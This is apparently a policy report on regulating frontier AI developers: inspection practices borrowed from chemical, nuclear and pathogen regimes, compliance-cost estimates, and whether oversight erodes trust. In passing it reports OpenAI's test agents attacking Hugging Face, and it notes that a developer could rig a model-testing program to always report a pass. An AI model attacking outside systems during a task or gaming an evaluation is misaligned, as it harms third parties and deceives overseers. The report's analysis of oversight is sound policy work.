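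Frequent inspections are also affordable because there are few firms. At the rate of the select agent programme (196 inspections for 230 registered sites), the roughly five companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier would get about four inspections a year in total. A regulator could do ten times as many with a small staff. But with so few firms, anonymous reports would give companies little protection. The OPCW can publish a finding about one of its 130 yearly visits without revealing which company it inspected. If an AI regulator announced that one of five developers had failed an inspection, reporters would probably identify it within days.

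The sites are also too large to hide, but analysts can see a plant without recognising its purpose. Before the war, foreign analysts hadn't identified Iraq's large Tarmiya complex as an enrichment plant. Satellite images of data centres have the same limit. Inspectors can use them to decide where to go, but would still need to check the declared compute against records inside.

Managed access is probably the most useful practice to borrow. An inspector who wants to know how large a training run was needs the job records and the number of chips, but not the training data or the code. The developer could show her the records on its own computer, with customers' names covered, and let her choose 12 of 60 clusters to examine. For a test of the model, a program could report only whether the model passed, much as a chemical analysis can be limited to showing whether a listed substance is present.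 The inspector would need to be able to check the program, because a developer could write one that always reported a pass.

When international inspectors visit an American chemical company, BIS officials help the company protect its secrets. An American AI developer might lack that help if the government itself were the inspector. The developer would then need a written right to shield certain things, and a judge or another neutral person who could settle disputes the same day.

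### Where the comparison fails

Nuclear accounting detects theft by finding missing material. If a thief takes 8 kg of plutonium, the plant's inventory comes up 8 kg short. However precise it is, this method can't protect a model's weights, because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place, so the inventory would still balance.

Pathogens are a better guide because they can multiply, just as model weights can be copied. Much of the select agent rules concerns who can enter the rooms where pathogens are kept, and an AI law could require similar clearance for people who can read the weights. A records check won't catch everyone. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist with authorised access at an Army laboratory, who died before any trial. A developer would also need to watch for large transfers and limit what any one employee can copy. Belfield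 wrote in 2024 that no AI company had security likely to stop criminal gangs or a disloyal employee.

Controls on software do little good once a copy gets out. Encryption programs spread this way, and so do AI models whose developers publish the weights. But one skilled programmer could write a strong encryption program, whereas training a frontier model takes a huge data centre. Governments therefore have a better chance of controlling new frontier models than they had with encryption, at least until someone steals or publishes one. The Commerce Department's brief attempt to license access to Fable 5 faced a different problem, because people can use a model without receiving a copy.

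The older regimes also mostly deal with known dangers. Chemists knew what sarin did before anyone wrote Schedule 1. AI developers often learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, as Belfield notes, so officials can't list it beforehand. The nearest precedent is the American rule on restricted experiments, which requires a laboratory to get approval before it tries certain kinds of work on listed agents, such as making one resistant to the drugs that treat it. The rule applies to the experiment because nobody can be sure of the result. An AI law could similarly require notice or extra security before certain kinds of training, such as training a model specifically to break into networks, even if nobody knew how well the training would work.

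Agreeing on a unit of danger is even harder. Some physicists think the significant quantity for plutonium, 8 kg, is too high because a skilled designer could make a bomb with much less. But the amount a bomb needs doesn't change from year to year, while the compute needed for a given AI ability keeps falling. If better algorithms halved it every year (an assumed rate), a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 3 × 10^24 in five years. That would be like the significant quantity for plutonium shrinking from 8 kg to 250 grams. Key length in encryption is the closer parallel, because the government's number there was out of date within a few years.

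The treaties and export rules are mainly designed to detect the diversion of dangerous items to harmful uses. A frontier model can do harm while it is still on the developer's computers and staff are using it as intended, as happened when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face. Checks on what leaves the developer's premises could miss such harm entirely. Nuclear power stations, which have resident inspectors, are one example of how to monitor daily operations. Laboratories are another, because the select agent rules require them to report accidents as well as thefts.

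Laboratories made 282 reports of loss or release to the US Federal Select Agent Program in 2024. Of these, 273 concerned releases, which include cases where a worker may only have been exposed. None of the releases made anyone ill. American officials thus already receive, on average, more than one near-miss report a year for each registered laboratory. The programme still issued 88% of its final inspection reports within its target of 30 business days in 2025, by its own account.

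## What compliance costs

Compliance cost is the staff time, outside fees and delay that a legal duty imposes on a company. Inspections, staff clearances and detailed records take up laboratory time that could go to research, and many people in the technology industry expect reporting laws to take research time from AI developers too.

President Trump opens Executive Order 14409 by attributing America's lead in AI partly to a refusal to stifle innovation "with overly burdensome regulation" (Federal Register). Business groups had already made similar objections to state bills. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked California's governor to veto SB 1047, arguing that its requirements were premature and would "duplicate the federal efforts" (*Newsom Letter SB 1047*, 2024). An industry coalition warned that the bill would confuse an "already-fragmenting AI regulatory landscape" in a letter published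 by the Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024). A year later, the trade association Chamber of Progress complained that SB 53 would put a "heavy administrative burden" on start-ups, in a letter reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

These complaints combine four claims: the paperwork is expensive, it favours large firms, differing state laws multiply it, and it delays releases. Someone could accept one and reject the rest.

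### A simple model

A developer's yearly cost can be written as

cost = F + (m × W) + (j × D) + L

F is the fixed staff time a company needs regardless of how many models it has. The company does W of work for each of its m covered models and D for each of the j jurisdictions where it files. L is the cost of any delay.

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not measured. Suppose a developer spends 2,000 hours a year on fixed work, such as keeping its framework up to date. It also spends 500 hours on each of four model releases and 200 hours on filings in each of five jurisdictions. At $150 an hour, the total of 5,000 hours costs $750,000, which is 0.075% of a $1 billion research budget but 3.75% of a $20 million one.

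Only work that the company wouldn't have done anyway counts as a cost of the law. Anthropic wrote in support of SB 53 that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other developers already follow (letter reprinted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models*, 2025). If four-fifths of the 5,000 hours were work of that kind, the law would add 1,000 hours, or $150,000. The real overlap is probably smaller, because once a misleading statement can bring a fine, lawyers will want to check documents that engineers used to publish on their own.

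Anthropic had a commercial reason to support the bill, which would impose costs on its rivals that it was already bearing. It made this point itself, arguing that without a law, developers would face growing incentives to cut back their safety and disclosure work to compete.

### The 5,000 hours

The most specific official estimate for frontier developers comes from the reporting rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed in 2024. BIS expected a burden of 5,000 hours a year "aggregated across all new respondents", according to the Federal Register. The illustrative developer above spends that much time on its own.

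Three trade groups divided the 5,000 hours by 15, the most companies that BIS thought its rule would cover, and got about 333 hours per company. That is the lowest average, because the same hours split among fewer companies would mean more for each. Five companies, for example, would average 1,000 hours each. In its comment on the rule, however, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce called 333 hours the maximum that BIS expected each company to spend.

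All three groups said the estimate was too low. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) wrote that it "vastly underestimates" the work. SIIA's *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) says that members' experience suggested the same, and the Chamber had surveyed its own members. None of the three offered its own figure, although their members were best placed to produce one.

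They may still be right. A total of 333 hours a year is about 83 hours per quarterly report. The Chamber listed five kinds of staff who would have to contribute: people who run the computing infrastructure, build the models, test them, forecast customers' demand, and give legal advice. Each group would have about 17 hours, or two working days, per report. That seems enough to confirm that nothing has changed, but not to answer new questions about security and red-team results.

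Bullock, who supported the rule, understated the burden when he wrote that it required little more than "an e-mail or two" every few months. That describes the notice, but not the detailed questions BIS would have sent afterwards.

Some of the expected work came from unclear drafting. Both CCIA and the Chamber asked whether a company would have to report the same computing cluster every quarter. The introduction to the rule said that companies with no changes could send "a simple notification to that effect", but the regulation itself didn't clearly say so for a cluster still in use, an omission BIS could have fixed with one sentence.

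The trade groups mainly wanted fewer reports. CCIA and SIIA proposed one or two a year, and the Chamber proposed one. In the model, this would reduce how often staff must collect the same information, though a yearly report would take longer to write than a quarterly one. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* raised the opposite concern, that even quarterly reports could miss a rapid breakthrough. It recommended that BIS be able to request extra reports between regular filings. A short yearly filing, plus a prompt notice when something important changes, would partly satisfy both sides.

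### Estimates for California, New York and Europe

The published estimates cover very different things, and all of them are forecasts.

| Rule | Who made the estimate | Estimate | Whose cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BIS reporting rule (2024, never final) | BIS | 5,000 hours a year in total | Up to 15 companies |
| California SB 53 (July 2025 text) | California Department of Justice | $1.1 million in the first year, then $2 million a year | The state |
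| EU AI Act (2021 proposal) | European Commission | €6,000–7,000 to comply, and €3,000–7,500 for checks | The supplier of one "high-risk" system worth about €170,000 |
| EU AI Act (2021 proposal) | Center for Data Innovation | €31 billion over five years | The European economy |

SB 53's supporters gave no figures for what the bill would cost companies. The co-sponsors called the requirements "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing", according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses. The Assembly privacy committee compared the duties, deadlines and penalties in SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, but gave no cost for either. Belfield also asserts, without figures, that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of developing a frontier model. That is very likely true of paperwork, since the computing for one covered training run can cost over $100 million.

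The European estimates are of little help here, partly because they predate the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's figures come to between 5% and 9% of the value of a typical high-risk system, such as software for screening job applicants. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021), from the Center for Data Innovation, part of the US think tank the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), gives a much higher estimate. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's study disputed that estimate, partly because many companies already do some of the required work.

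Outside auditors could easily cost more than the paperwork. If a very large developer under the pending FRONTIER Act paid for ten verifiers, each working 1,800 hours a year at $300 an hour, it would spend $5.4 million a year, about seven times the cost of the 5,000 hours of paperwork. The act's top tier starts at $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, so this would be at most about 0.16% of the developer's average yearly AI development spending.

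The July version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire outside auditors from 2030. Encode (2025), one of the bill's sponsors, supported that version in a letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee. The legislature later removed the audit requirement. Removing it may have saved the companies more than any cut to the paperwork could have, but the state also lost its check on whether the companies' reports were true.

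### Does it favour large firms?

Fixed costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget, 50 times larger in the example. But a company with a $20 million research budget can't train a model that these laws cover, because a run of 10^26 operations costs about $139 million at the chip price assumed earlier. In 2024, BIS similarly described every company above its thresholds as "well-resourced".

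SIIA worried that the federal rule would burden start-ups, and Chamber of Progress said the same of SB 53. The final version of SB 53 answers most of this complaint, because the legislature raised the revenue threshold for the heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. A company that has just passed $500 million would lose 0.15% of its revenue if it spent the whole $750,000, which gives it little reason to stay small.

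Other business groups objected to the exemption itself. The California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet wrote that SB 53 should focus on the model's risk rather than the developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that small companies can build powerful models. Their point about risk is reasonable, but a law based on it would cover the small firms that Chamber of Progress wanted to protect.

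Supporters of the FRONTIER Act say its size tiers answer the objection that it would create red tape. Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin said the bill would let smaller innovators build technology instead of "navigating unnecessary federal red tape", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). But a small firm that fine-tunes someone else's frontier model may still face red tape, because the bill's wording leaves unclear whether its duties apply to such a firm.

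ITIF's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) argued that the 2024 rule could burden open-source projects disproportionately because they don't fit traditional models of ownership. BIS wanted to know who owned and possessed a model's weights, which is easy for a company to answer but not for a group of volunteers whose model sits on thousands of computers. Few such groups can afford a frontier training run, so a law could assign the reporting duty to whoever pays for the run and exempt people who later download the model.

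### How much differing laws add

Adding a jurisdiction is cheap if it accepts a report that the company has already written. In the example, each one adds 200 hours, or $30,000 a year. If all five jurisdictions instead required their own separate assessment of each of the four models, the company would need 13,000 hours:

2,000 + 5 × (4 × 500 + 200) = 13,000

The cost would rise to $1.95 million. So the number of states matters less than whether their requirements are the same. The requirements are mostly the same now, because New York and Illinois closely followed California, and the United States is far from having 50 different regimes.

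Shared forms would keep the cost down. SIIA asked BIS to align its questions with the European Code of Practice, then still in preparation. SIIA and CCIA also wanted BIS to use a method of counting training compute proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. If every authority counted operations the same way, a developer could calculate the total once. Regulators would need to check the method carefully, though, because the companies that wrote it have an interest in a low total.

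Authorities could also accept one another's reports. SB 53 allows California's Office of Emergency Services (OES) to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for its own incident reporting if the federal standard is at least as strict. A company would then need to follow only one set of rules. Congress has not yet passed a reporting statute that OES could designate, but this provision could reduce duplication once it does. SB 53 also stops California cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

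Companies would prefer Congress to preempt state laws. Members of Congress disagree about whether federal law should be a floor, which would let states set stricter rules, or a ceiling, which would not. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would be a ceiling, but its co-author Lori Trahan now wants a floor. Ted Lieu, who will join the House Democratic leadership in January, would reject a ceiling and is drafting a testing, auditing and disclosure bill with a floor, according to Broadband Breakfast. He has also asked industry whether it would rather deal with one federal regulator or 50 state ones.

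In the example, a ceiling that removed the duties of three states would save a developer $90,000 a year if the states already accepted a shared report, and $990,000 if each required a separate assessment. Neither sum is large for a frontier developer, so paperwork costs are a weak argument for taking away states' power to protect their residents. A floor would preserve some of the savings. If one state wanted incident reports within 72 hours and another within 15 days, a company could send the same report to both within 72 hours. The company would save much less if the states defined an incident differently.

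The better argument for a ceiling is that state laws could delay a release. If one state required its own review before release, a developer might have to either wait to release the model anywhere or withhold it from that state. Congress could prevent this by preempting only state approval requirements and leaving stricter state reporting laws in place.

The history of SB 1047 is a reason to be cautious about a ceiling. In August 2024, the Chamber objected that the bill would duplicate federal work. In October, it complained that the proposed federal reporting rule was too burdensome. The following January, President Trump revoked the order behind that rule, leaving no federal reporting scheme for a state law to duplicate. A law that blocked the states before a federal scheme was working could leave companies with no reporting duties.

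### Delay costs far more than paperwork

If a review delays the release of a product that a developer expects to earn $5 billion a year by 30 days, the developer defers about $410 million of revenue. That is nearly 550 times the cost of the 5,000 hours.

If the product still sells for a full year after launching 30 days late, the company mainly loses the use of the revenue for those 30 days. At an interest rate of 10% a year, that would cost about $41 million. But if a rival's model will replace the product on a fixed date, the company loses the whole $410 million, minus what it would have spent serving customers. Frontier models quickly go out of date, so the cost could be nearer the higher figure.

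The delay also depends on when the review starts. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to consider allowing for up to 30 days of government access under Executive Order 14409 in their release schedules. If a company gives officials the model while its own staff still have 21 days of testing to do, a 30-day review adds only nine days, which would defer about $123 million in the example. But officials would start with an unfinished version and might have to repeat some tests.

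Reporting needn't delay anything, since a company that only has to file a report, as under the 2024 rule or SB 53, doesn't have to wait for permission. Delay is therefore a strong objection to licensing and compulsory review but a weak one to reporting. The objection also applies to informal government pressure. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 waited 13 days between its preview and its general release, and Anthropic's Fable 5 was offline for about 19 days. The lengths of these delays are public, but what they cost the companies can still only be guessed.

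### Inspections and jobs in California

Some opponents fear that oversight will also make companies shrink or move away. Workplace safety offers better evidence on this than AI does. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) examines inspections by California's safety regulator of randomly chosen workplaces in dangerous industries.

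Random selection matters because inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or a complaint, and injuries there would probably fall back towards their usual level even without an inspection. The researchers avoided this problem by comparing 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't.

Injury rates fell by 9.4% at the inspected workplaces compared with the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The researchers found no evidence that the inspected companies lost jobs or sales, had worse credit ratings, or were more likely to close.

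A study of this size could miss a small loss of jobs, but it is good evidence that safety inspections don't have to cause large losses. It is weaker evidence of how much inspections would improve safety at AI developers. Workplace inspectors look for familiar hazards, such as a machine without a guard, and injuries are common enough to count. A frontier developer might go years without a catastrophe whether or not anyone inspected it. Researchers could count smaller failures instead, such as alerts that nobody opened, but they couldn't run a comparable experiment with only about five very large developers.

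The evidence from pathogen laboratories is less reassuring. Anthrax research became much more expensive after the rules tightened, though a surge in funding may explain much of the increase. Occasional inspections would probably burden AI developers less than rules that require permission or a new record for every routine step.

### What it costs to read the reports

Governments may spend more on reading reports than companies spend on writing them. BIS expected companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on reporting, which would cost $750,000 at $150 an hour. California's Department of Justice expected to spend $2 million a year on SB 53, according to the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The comparison is rough, because the state's figure covers a different law and includes investigations and enforcement as well as reading.

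The department wanted eight staff and some outside consultants, and said it couldn't do the work without extra money. It made this estimate when the bill still required companies to send incident reports to the Attorney General. The legislature later had the reports go to OES instead, but the Senate's analysis of the final bill repeated the old figure. The Senate Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) lists the governor's proposed 2026–27 budget for OES as $3 billion and 1,914 positions. Eight more positions would be a small addition, but most of that budget goes to grants and disaster funding, and people who manage those can't necessarily judge a test of a model's hacking skill.

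CCIA warned that quarterly reports would also burden BIS, and SIIA thought an "overwhelming volume of data" could make the information less useful. The volume looks manageable. Fifteen companies reporting four times a year would send 60 reports. If each took an official 40 hours, BIS would need 2,400 hours of work a year, or between one and two full-time staff. Even at 400 hours each, it would need about 13 full-time staff.

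The reporting format also affects the cost. SIIA wanted companies to be able to answer some questions at length, because safety practices are changing and a simple answer could mislead. Longer answers take more time to read and are harder to compare. A regulator could ask for standard figures first and let the company explain anything unusual below them.

Expertise is likely to be the larger expense. California's eight positions were for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, so the state would probably have had to rely on its consultants for knowledge of frontier models. Such experts can earn far more at the companies whose reports they would be reading. To spare taxpayers the cost, a government could charge developers a fee, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does with the companies it regulates. Divided among five developers, California's $2 million would be $400,000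 each.

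## Whether oversight erodes trust

Developers can estimate how much staff time oversight takes and how much delay it causes, but they can't easily estimate the harm if it also makes companies, officials and the public trust each other less. Critics who raise this worry may mean trust between companies and officials, between companies and the public, or between officials and the public, and a rule can strengthen one of these while weakening another.

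Officials trust a developer when they rely on its account without checking it. One worry is that a legal duty would end the informal cooperation they now get. Four developers let METR's evaluators study their most capable internal models, although no law required it. If a statute specified what developers had to provide, their lawyers might advise them to provide nothing more. MeriTalk quotes Jay Clayton, who heads Trump's AI task force, asking for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with companies. But in the same interview he said that companies are responsible when their products hack websites, and that Americans want the government to police them. Companies will be guarded with an official who may later accuse them of wrongdoing.

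Developers have to trust officials to keep their secrets and treat them fairly. The letter that took Fable 5 offline and the secret review framework gave developers reasons for doubt. De Mooy warns that when officials can decide as they like, the process comes to depend on relationships and too often on politics. If a company's managers believe they are dealing with such a process, they will see every report as something officials could use to punish them and will write as little as they can.

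The public has to decide whether to believe AI developers and whether to believe the people who check them. An official audit might reassure people who should stay worried. Frequent public reports of failures might also make people distrust careful companies along with careless ones.

### O'Neill and Power on audit

The philosopher Onora O'Neill made the best-known argument that checks can damage the trust they are supposed to secure. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, she starts from the point that no system of checks is complete. Whoever checks the auditors could also be checked, so at some stage people have to trust somebody without a guarantee.

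In her account, the harm arises because governments pick performance indicators that are easy to count, and professionals then aim to score well on them. A school has a reason to choose an exam board with easier papers, even if the course is worse. A hospital can shorten its waiting list by favouring quick procedures over more urgent ones. When the public notices, it trusts schools and hospitals less, although these institutions are only doing what the system rewards.

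An AI regulator could make the same mistake. Suppose a developer's staff read 3,200 changes to training code in a quarter and spend 30 minutes on each. If a regulator told the developer to double the number, the same staff could read 6,400 changes at 15 minutes each. The reported figure would double, but staff would spend no more time looking for sabotage and might find less of it.

O'Neill's evidence that accountability has lowered trust is weaker. She observes that reports of mistrust grew while governments were adding controls. Other things could explain that growth, and she argues in the same lectures that what people tell pollsters is a poor guide to whom they actually trust. Her conclusion, that governments may have been imposing the wrong kinds of accountability, is suitably tentative.

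Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, coined the term "audit explosion" for the growth of checking. He argued that auditors increasingly examine an organisation's control systems instead of its work, so organisations build systems that are easy to audit. In *The audit society*, a reassessment of his earlier book of the same title, Power (2000) conceded that many of the book's claims needed more empirical support and that the explosion might be mainly British.

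In a later lecture, *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill separates trust from trustworthiness. Trust is only worth having if the person who receives it deserves it, and untrustworthy people have to hide that they are untrustworthy. An audit can therefore give an organisation reasons to behave better and give outsiders evidence for deciding whether to rely on it. Some audits do only the first. For example, the confidential summaries that developers send California may make a company more careful with its internal models, but nobody outside a small office can use them to judge the company.

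### The control experiments

In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested whether people give less when someone controls them, which is a narrower question than the one O'Neill's argument raises. They paired students in Zurich. One student in each pair, the agent, had 120 points and the other, the principal, had none. The agent could give the principal any number of points, and the experimenters doubled the gift. A purely selfish agent would give nothing.

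Before the agent chose how much to give, the principal could either set a minimum or leave the choice open. The minimum was 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the group. Each agent said how much they would give with and without the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average gift if left free | Average gift under the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
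| 20 points | 26.7 | 25.4 |

Control did the most damage with the lowest minimum. It cut the average gift by half, so the principal received about 24 points after doubling instead of 50. Agents who gave less mostly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. The loss almost disappeared when the minimum was 20 points, because the higher minimum made up for most of the lost goodwill.

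Other researchers have found much smaller effects. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the 5-point and 10-point versions four times with 476 students. Their results largely conflicted with the original ones. Control still reduced goodwill somewhat, but usually by too little to outweigh the gain from the minimum.

Falk and Kosfeld also ran a version in which the experimenters set the minimum instead of the principal. Agents gave more under that rule than when the principal chose to impose the same minimum. This is some reason to expect a developer to resent a letter addressed to it alone more than a statute that covers every large developer.

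The results are hard to extend much further. The students played anonymously for small sums, and any points they gave were gifts. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has shareholders and lawyers, deals with the same officials for years, and usually shares information because it expects something in return. The experiment can't show whether its board would resent a reporting duty the way a student resents a required minimum gift. Still, companies act through people, and an engineer who feels insulted by an audit can answer each question truthfully without volunteering anything more.

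The average is also the wrong thing to measure if the worst company poses most of the danger. Suppose five developers each have ten serious incidents a year. Without a law, four of them report nine each and the fifth reports one, so officials hear of 37. Under a law that everyone resents, each reports eight, so officials hear of 40. The four good companies have become slightly less open, but the fifth now hides two incidents instead of nine. (These figures are invented, and the result would change if resentment cut reporting much further.)

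### Inspectors in nursing homes

Australia's nursing home inspections offer better evidence on how organisations react to oversight. The federal government began taking over inspections from the states in 1987, with 31 standards for results such as residents' health care, privacy and safety. At least two inspectors, one of them a trained nurse, visited each home for an average of six and a half hours. They then discussed their draft ratings with the staff, and the home had six weeks to object to the final report.

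Braithwaite (1994), in *Trust and Compliance*, used data from 410 of these homes to test whether managers respond to an inspector's trust by complying or by abusing it. Compliance improved after visits in which managers believed that inspectors had treated them as trustworthy. Braithwaite therefore recommends that regulators begin with dialogue and trust, and turn to punishment when a company abuses that trust. But inspectors were more distrustful of homes that they thought were slipping into poor care, so some of the managers who felt trusted may have been running homes that would have improved anyway.

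*Why openness with health inspectors pays* (1994) reports that homes with poor care were typically not open with inspectors, and that inspectors who got good information could help a home improve. Homes did best after visits by teams that condemned poor care but treated managers with respect, and did less well after visits by lenient teams. Compliance fell after visits by teams that stigmatised managers.

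Makkai and Braithwaite (1996), in *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance*, examined which parts of fair treatment predict compliance. They compared each nursing home's scores at two inspections, mostly 18 to 20 months apart, and asked directors whether the inspectors had been consistent, unbiased, respectful of their rights, open to correction and willing to listen. A score combining all five answers didn't predict which of the 192 homes in the analysis would improve, and neither did directors' fear of penalties. When the five were taken separately, only the director's sense of having had some say in the process predicted improvement.

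Praise was also a strong predictor. A score one standard deviation higher on the researchers' praise scale was associated with meeting about 1.5 more of the 31 standards at the second inspection.

Inspectors might have given higher ratings to directors who argued with them, which would produce the same pattern without any better care. Makkai and Braithwaite call this explanation obvious and strong. They note that independent inspectors who rated the same homes agreed very closely, which counts against directors having talked their ratings up. They still want better-designed studies, ideally experiments, to rule it out. They also warn against applying the results too widely. Directors in their sample already accepted 28.5 of the 31 ratings on average, so there was little hostility for fair treatment to reduce. A regulator and an AI developer would probably start with much less agreement about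 what counts as safe.

Makkai and Braithwaite quote the head of an American nursing home association as saying that an owner who thought a fine unfair would take the money from residents' food or medical supplies and blame the officials. An AI developer could react to a penalty in the same way by cutting its safety team. A regulator could guard against this by ordering the company to fix the fault and checking that it has done so, as well as fining it.

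### What companies fear will happen to their reports

Companies worry that someone will steal or leak what they report, that opponents will use it in court, or that officials will turn it against them.

The first fear has some basis. In January 2024, hackers got into an online system where CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, kept chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that the hackers had copied the data, but it couldn't rule out that they had seen some of it. CISA also helps run the review of AI models under Executive Order 14409.

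California's suit against OpenAI shows that what a company tells investigators can be used in court. In the complaint, the attorney general contrasts the number of incidents OpenAI had published with the larger number it had disclosed to investigators. A cautious lawyer might advise the next company to tell investigators less. But the attorney general could not have drawn that contrast if OpenAI had published as much as it told the state, so the case also gives companies a reason to publish more.

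| Law | What it protects | Exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defense Production Act, section 705 | Officials may not disclose answers that a company asks them to keep confidential; a wilful breach can bring a year in prison | The president can allow disclosure on finding that secrecy would harm the national defence |
| California SB 53 | Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public records requests | The state may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies and the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security |
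| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Authorities must protect trade secrets, including source code, and request only the data they strictly need | Authorities may issue warnings and exchange information, including with foreign regulators that have agreed to keep it confidential; EU law also shields people who reveal trade secrets to expose wrongdoing |

These laws mostly control who can see a report and do much less to limit how officials can use it. The confidentiality clause in the Defense Production Act doesn't bar the government from using a company's answer against it in a case. SB 53 gives developers no immunity for what they report. It exempts the state's copy of a report from public records requests, but someone suing the developer could still ask a court to order the developer to produce its own copy.

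SB 53's exception for the federal government could also deter some companies from reporting in detail. A developer that trusts California officials but is in a dispute with the White House has to consider that the state may share its incident report with federal officials. It can't withhold the report for that reason, but it can leave out detail that the law doesn't clearly require.

In a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, Congress limited the use of reports as evidence, much as the pending AI Incident Reporting Act would. The drawback is that a company could report a serious failure in order to gain this protection, and prosecutors would then have to prove what happened from other records. They could usually do so if the law also required the company to keep its logs.

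### How aviation gets candid reports

Aviation officials once faced similar fears. In December 1974, a TWA airliner crashed into a hill in Virginia while descending towards Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same hill about six weeks earlier. The crew told United, which warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines.

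The Federal Aviation Administration started a reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the programme in 1976. NASA still runs it as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send NASA accounts of what went wrong, with their names on a separate strip of the form. Analysts may call the reporter with questions. They then remove the identifying details and return the strip, stamped with the date, as proof that the person reported. They put many of the accounts into a public database, alert the FAA to urgent hazards, and describe useful cases in a monthly newsletter. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed a reporter's identity.

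FAA regulations bar the agency from using these reports for enforcement, except where they concern accidents or crimes. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it can still record that the pilot broke a rule. But it won't impose a fine or suspension if the pilot:

- broke the rule inadvertently;
- didn't commit a crime, have an accident or show a lack of competence;
- has no other recorded violation in the past five years;
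- sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

A pilot who flies drunk or deliberately ignores an instruction gains nothing by reporting it. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the name of the person who filed them.

The protection NASA's system gives individuals would be the easiest part to transfer to AI. Hardly any company could stay anonymous with only about five very large developers, but an engineer at one of them might, since thousands of people work there and an outside body could remove details that point to one team. The body receiving the reports would need to be separate from the agency that issues fines, as NASA is from the FAA. A regulator could learn from the reports about problems it hadn't thought to ask about, but couldn't use them to work out how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary.

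The FAA's separate programme for airlines has a less encouraging history. Airlines can usually avoid a fine for an inadvertent violation if they report it before the FAA discovers it, stop it at once and fix the cause. In March 2007, Southwest Airlines used the programme to report that 46 of its aircraft had missed compulsory checks for cracks. An FAA supervisor let it keep flying them for several days, and six turned out to have cracks. Two FAA inspectors told Congress, where investigators blamed an overly close relationship between the airline and the agency. Southwest paid $7.5 million to settle the case in 2009.

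The Southwest supervisor trusted the airline too much, and passengers bore the risk. So a safe harbour for AI developers should apply only while the company keeps the faulty system switched off or contained. Someone other than the company's usual contact at the agency should confirm this.

### The case that trust needs checks

Many campaigners would reject the trust objection on the grounds that officials and the public have no good reason to trust developers in the first place. In their September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and its co-signatories wrote that the leading companies had repeatedly broken the public's trust by releasing products that endanger users, and had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. They concluded that AI laboratories "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The long delays before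 some of this year's disclosures support their complaint about openness.

The argument is strongest where outsiders can't check a claim themselves. If a developer says its internal models are under control, people have little evidence for judging whether this is true. An independent check would supply some. A trustworthy company would benefit, because it could distinguish itself from a rival making the same claim falsely.

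The letter cites no surveys, but surveys suggest that Americans want rules for AI. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology and security think tank, surveyed 3,128 US adults in April and May 2025. Eighty per cent said the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, while 9% said it should develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The question didn't mention any particular rule, its cost, or who would enforce it, so the result doesn't support one kind of oversight over another.

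Americans have much less confidence in the government that would write the rules and the companies that would follow them. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 62% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. Yet 58% were more worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% were more worried that it would go too far.

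These answers are consistent if people want someone to check the companies but doubt that the government can do it well. A secret government review does little to reassure them, because they would have to trust officials' judgment of the companies, and they doubt both. In another Pew survey, of 3,605 US adults in March 2025, 44% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. That result is more favorable to the government, but the question was worded differently and a new president had taken office, so the two results don't show a trend. The November 2026 exit poll measured how much AI mattered to voters, not whom they trusted.

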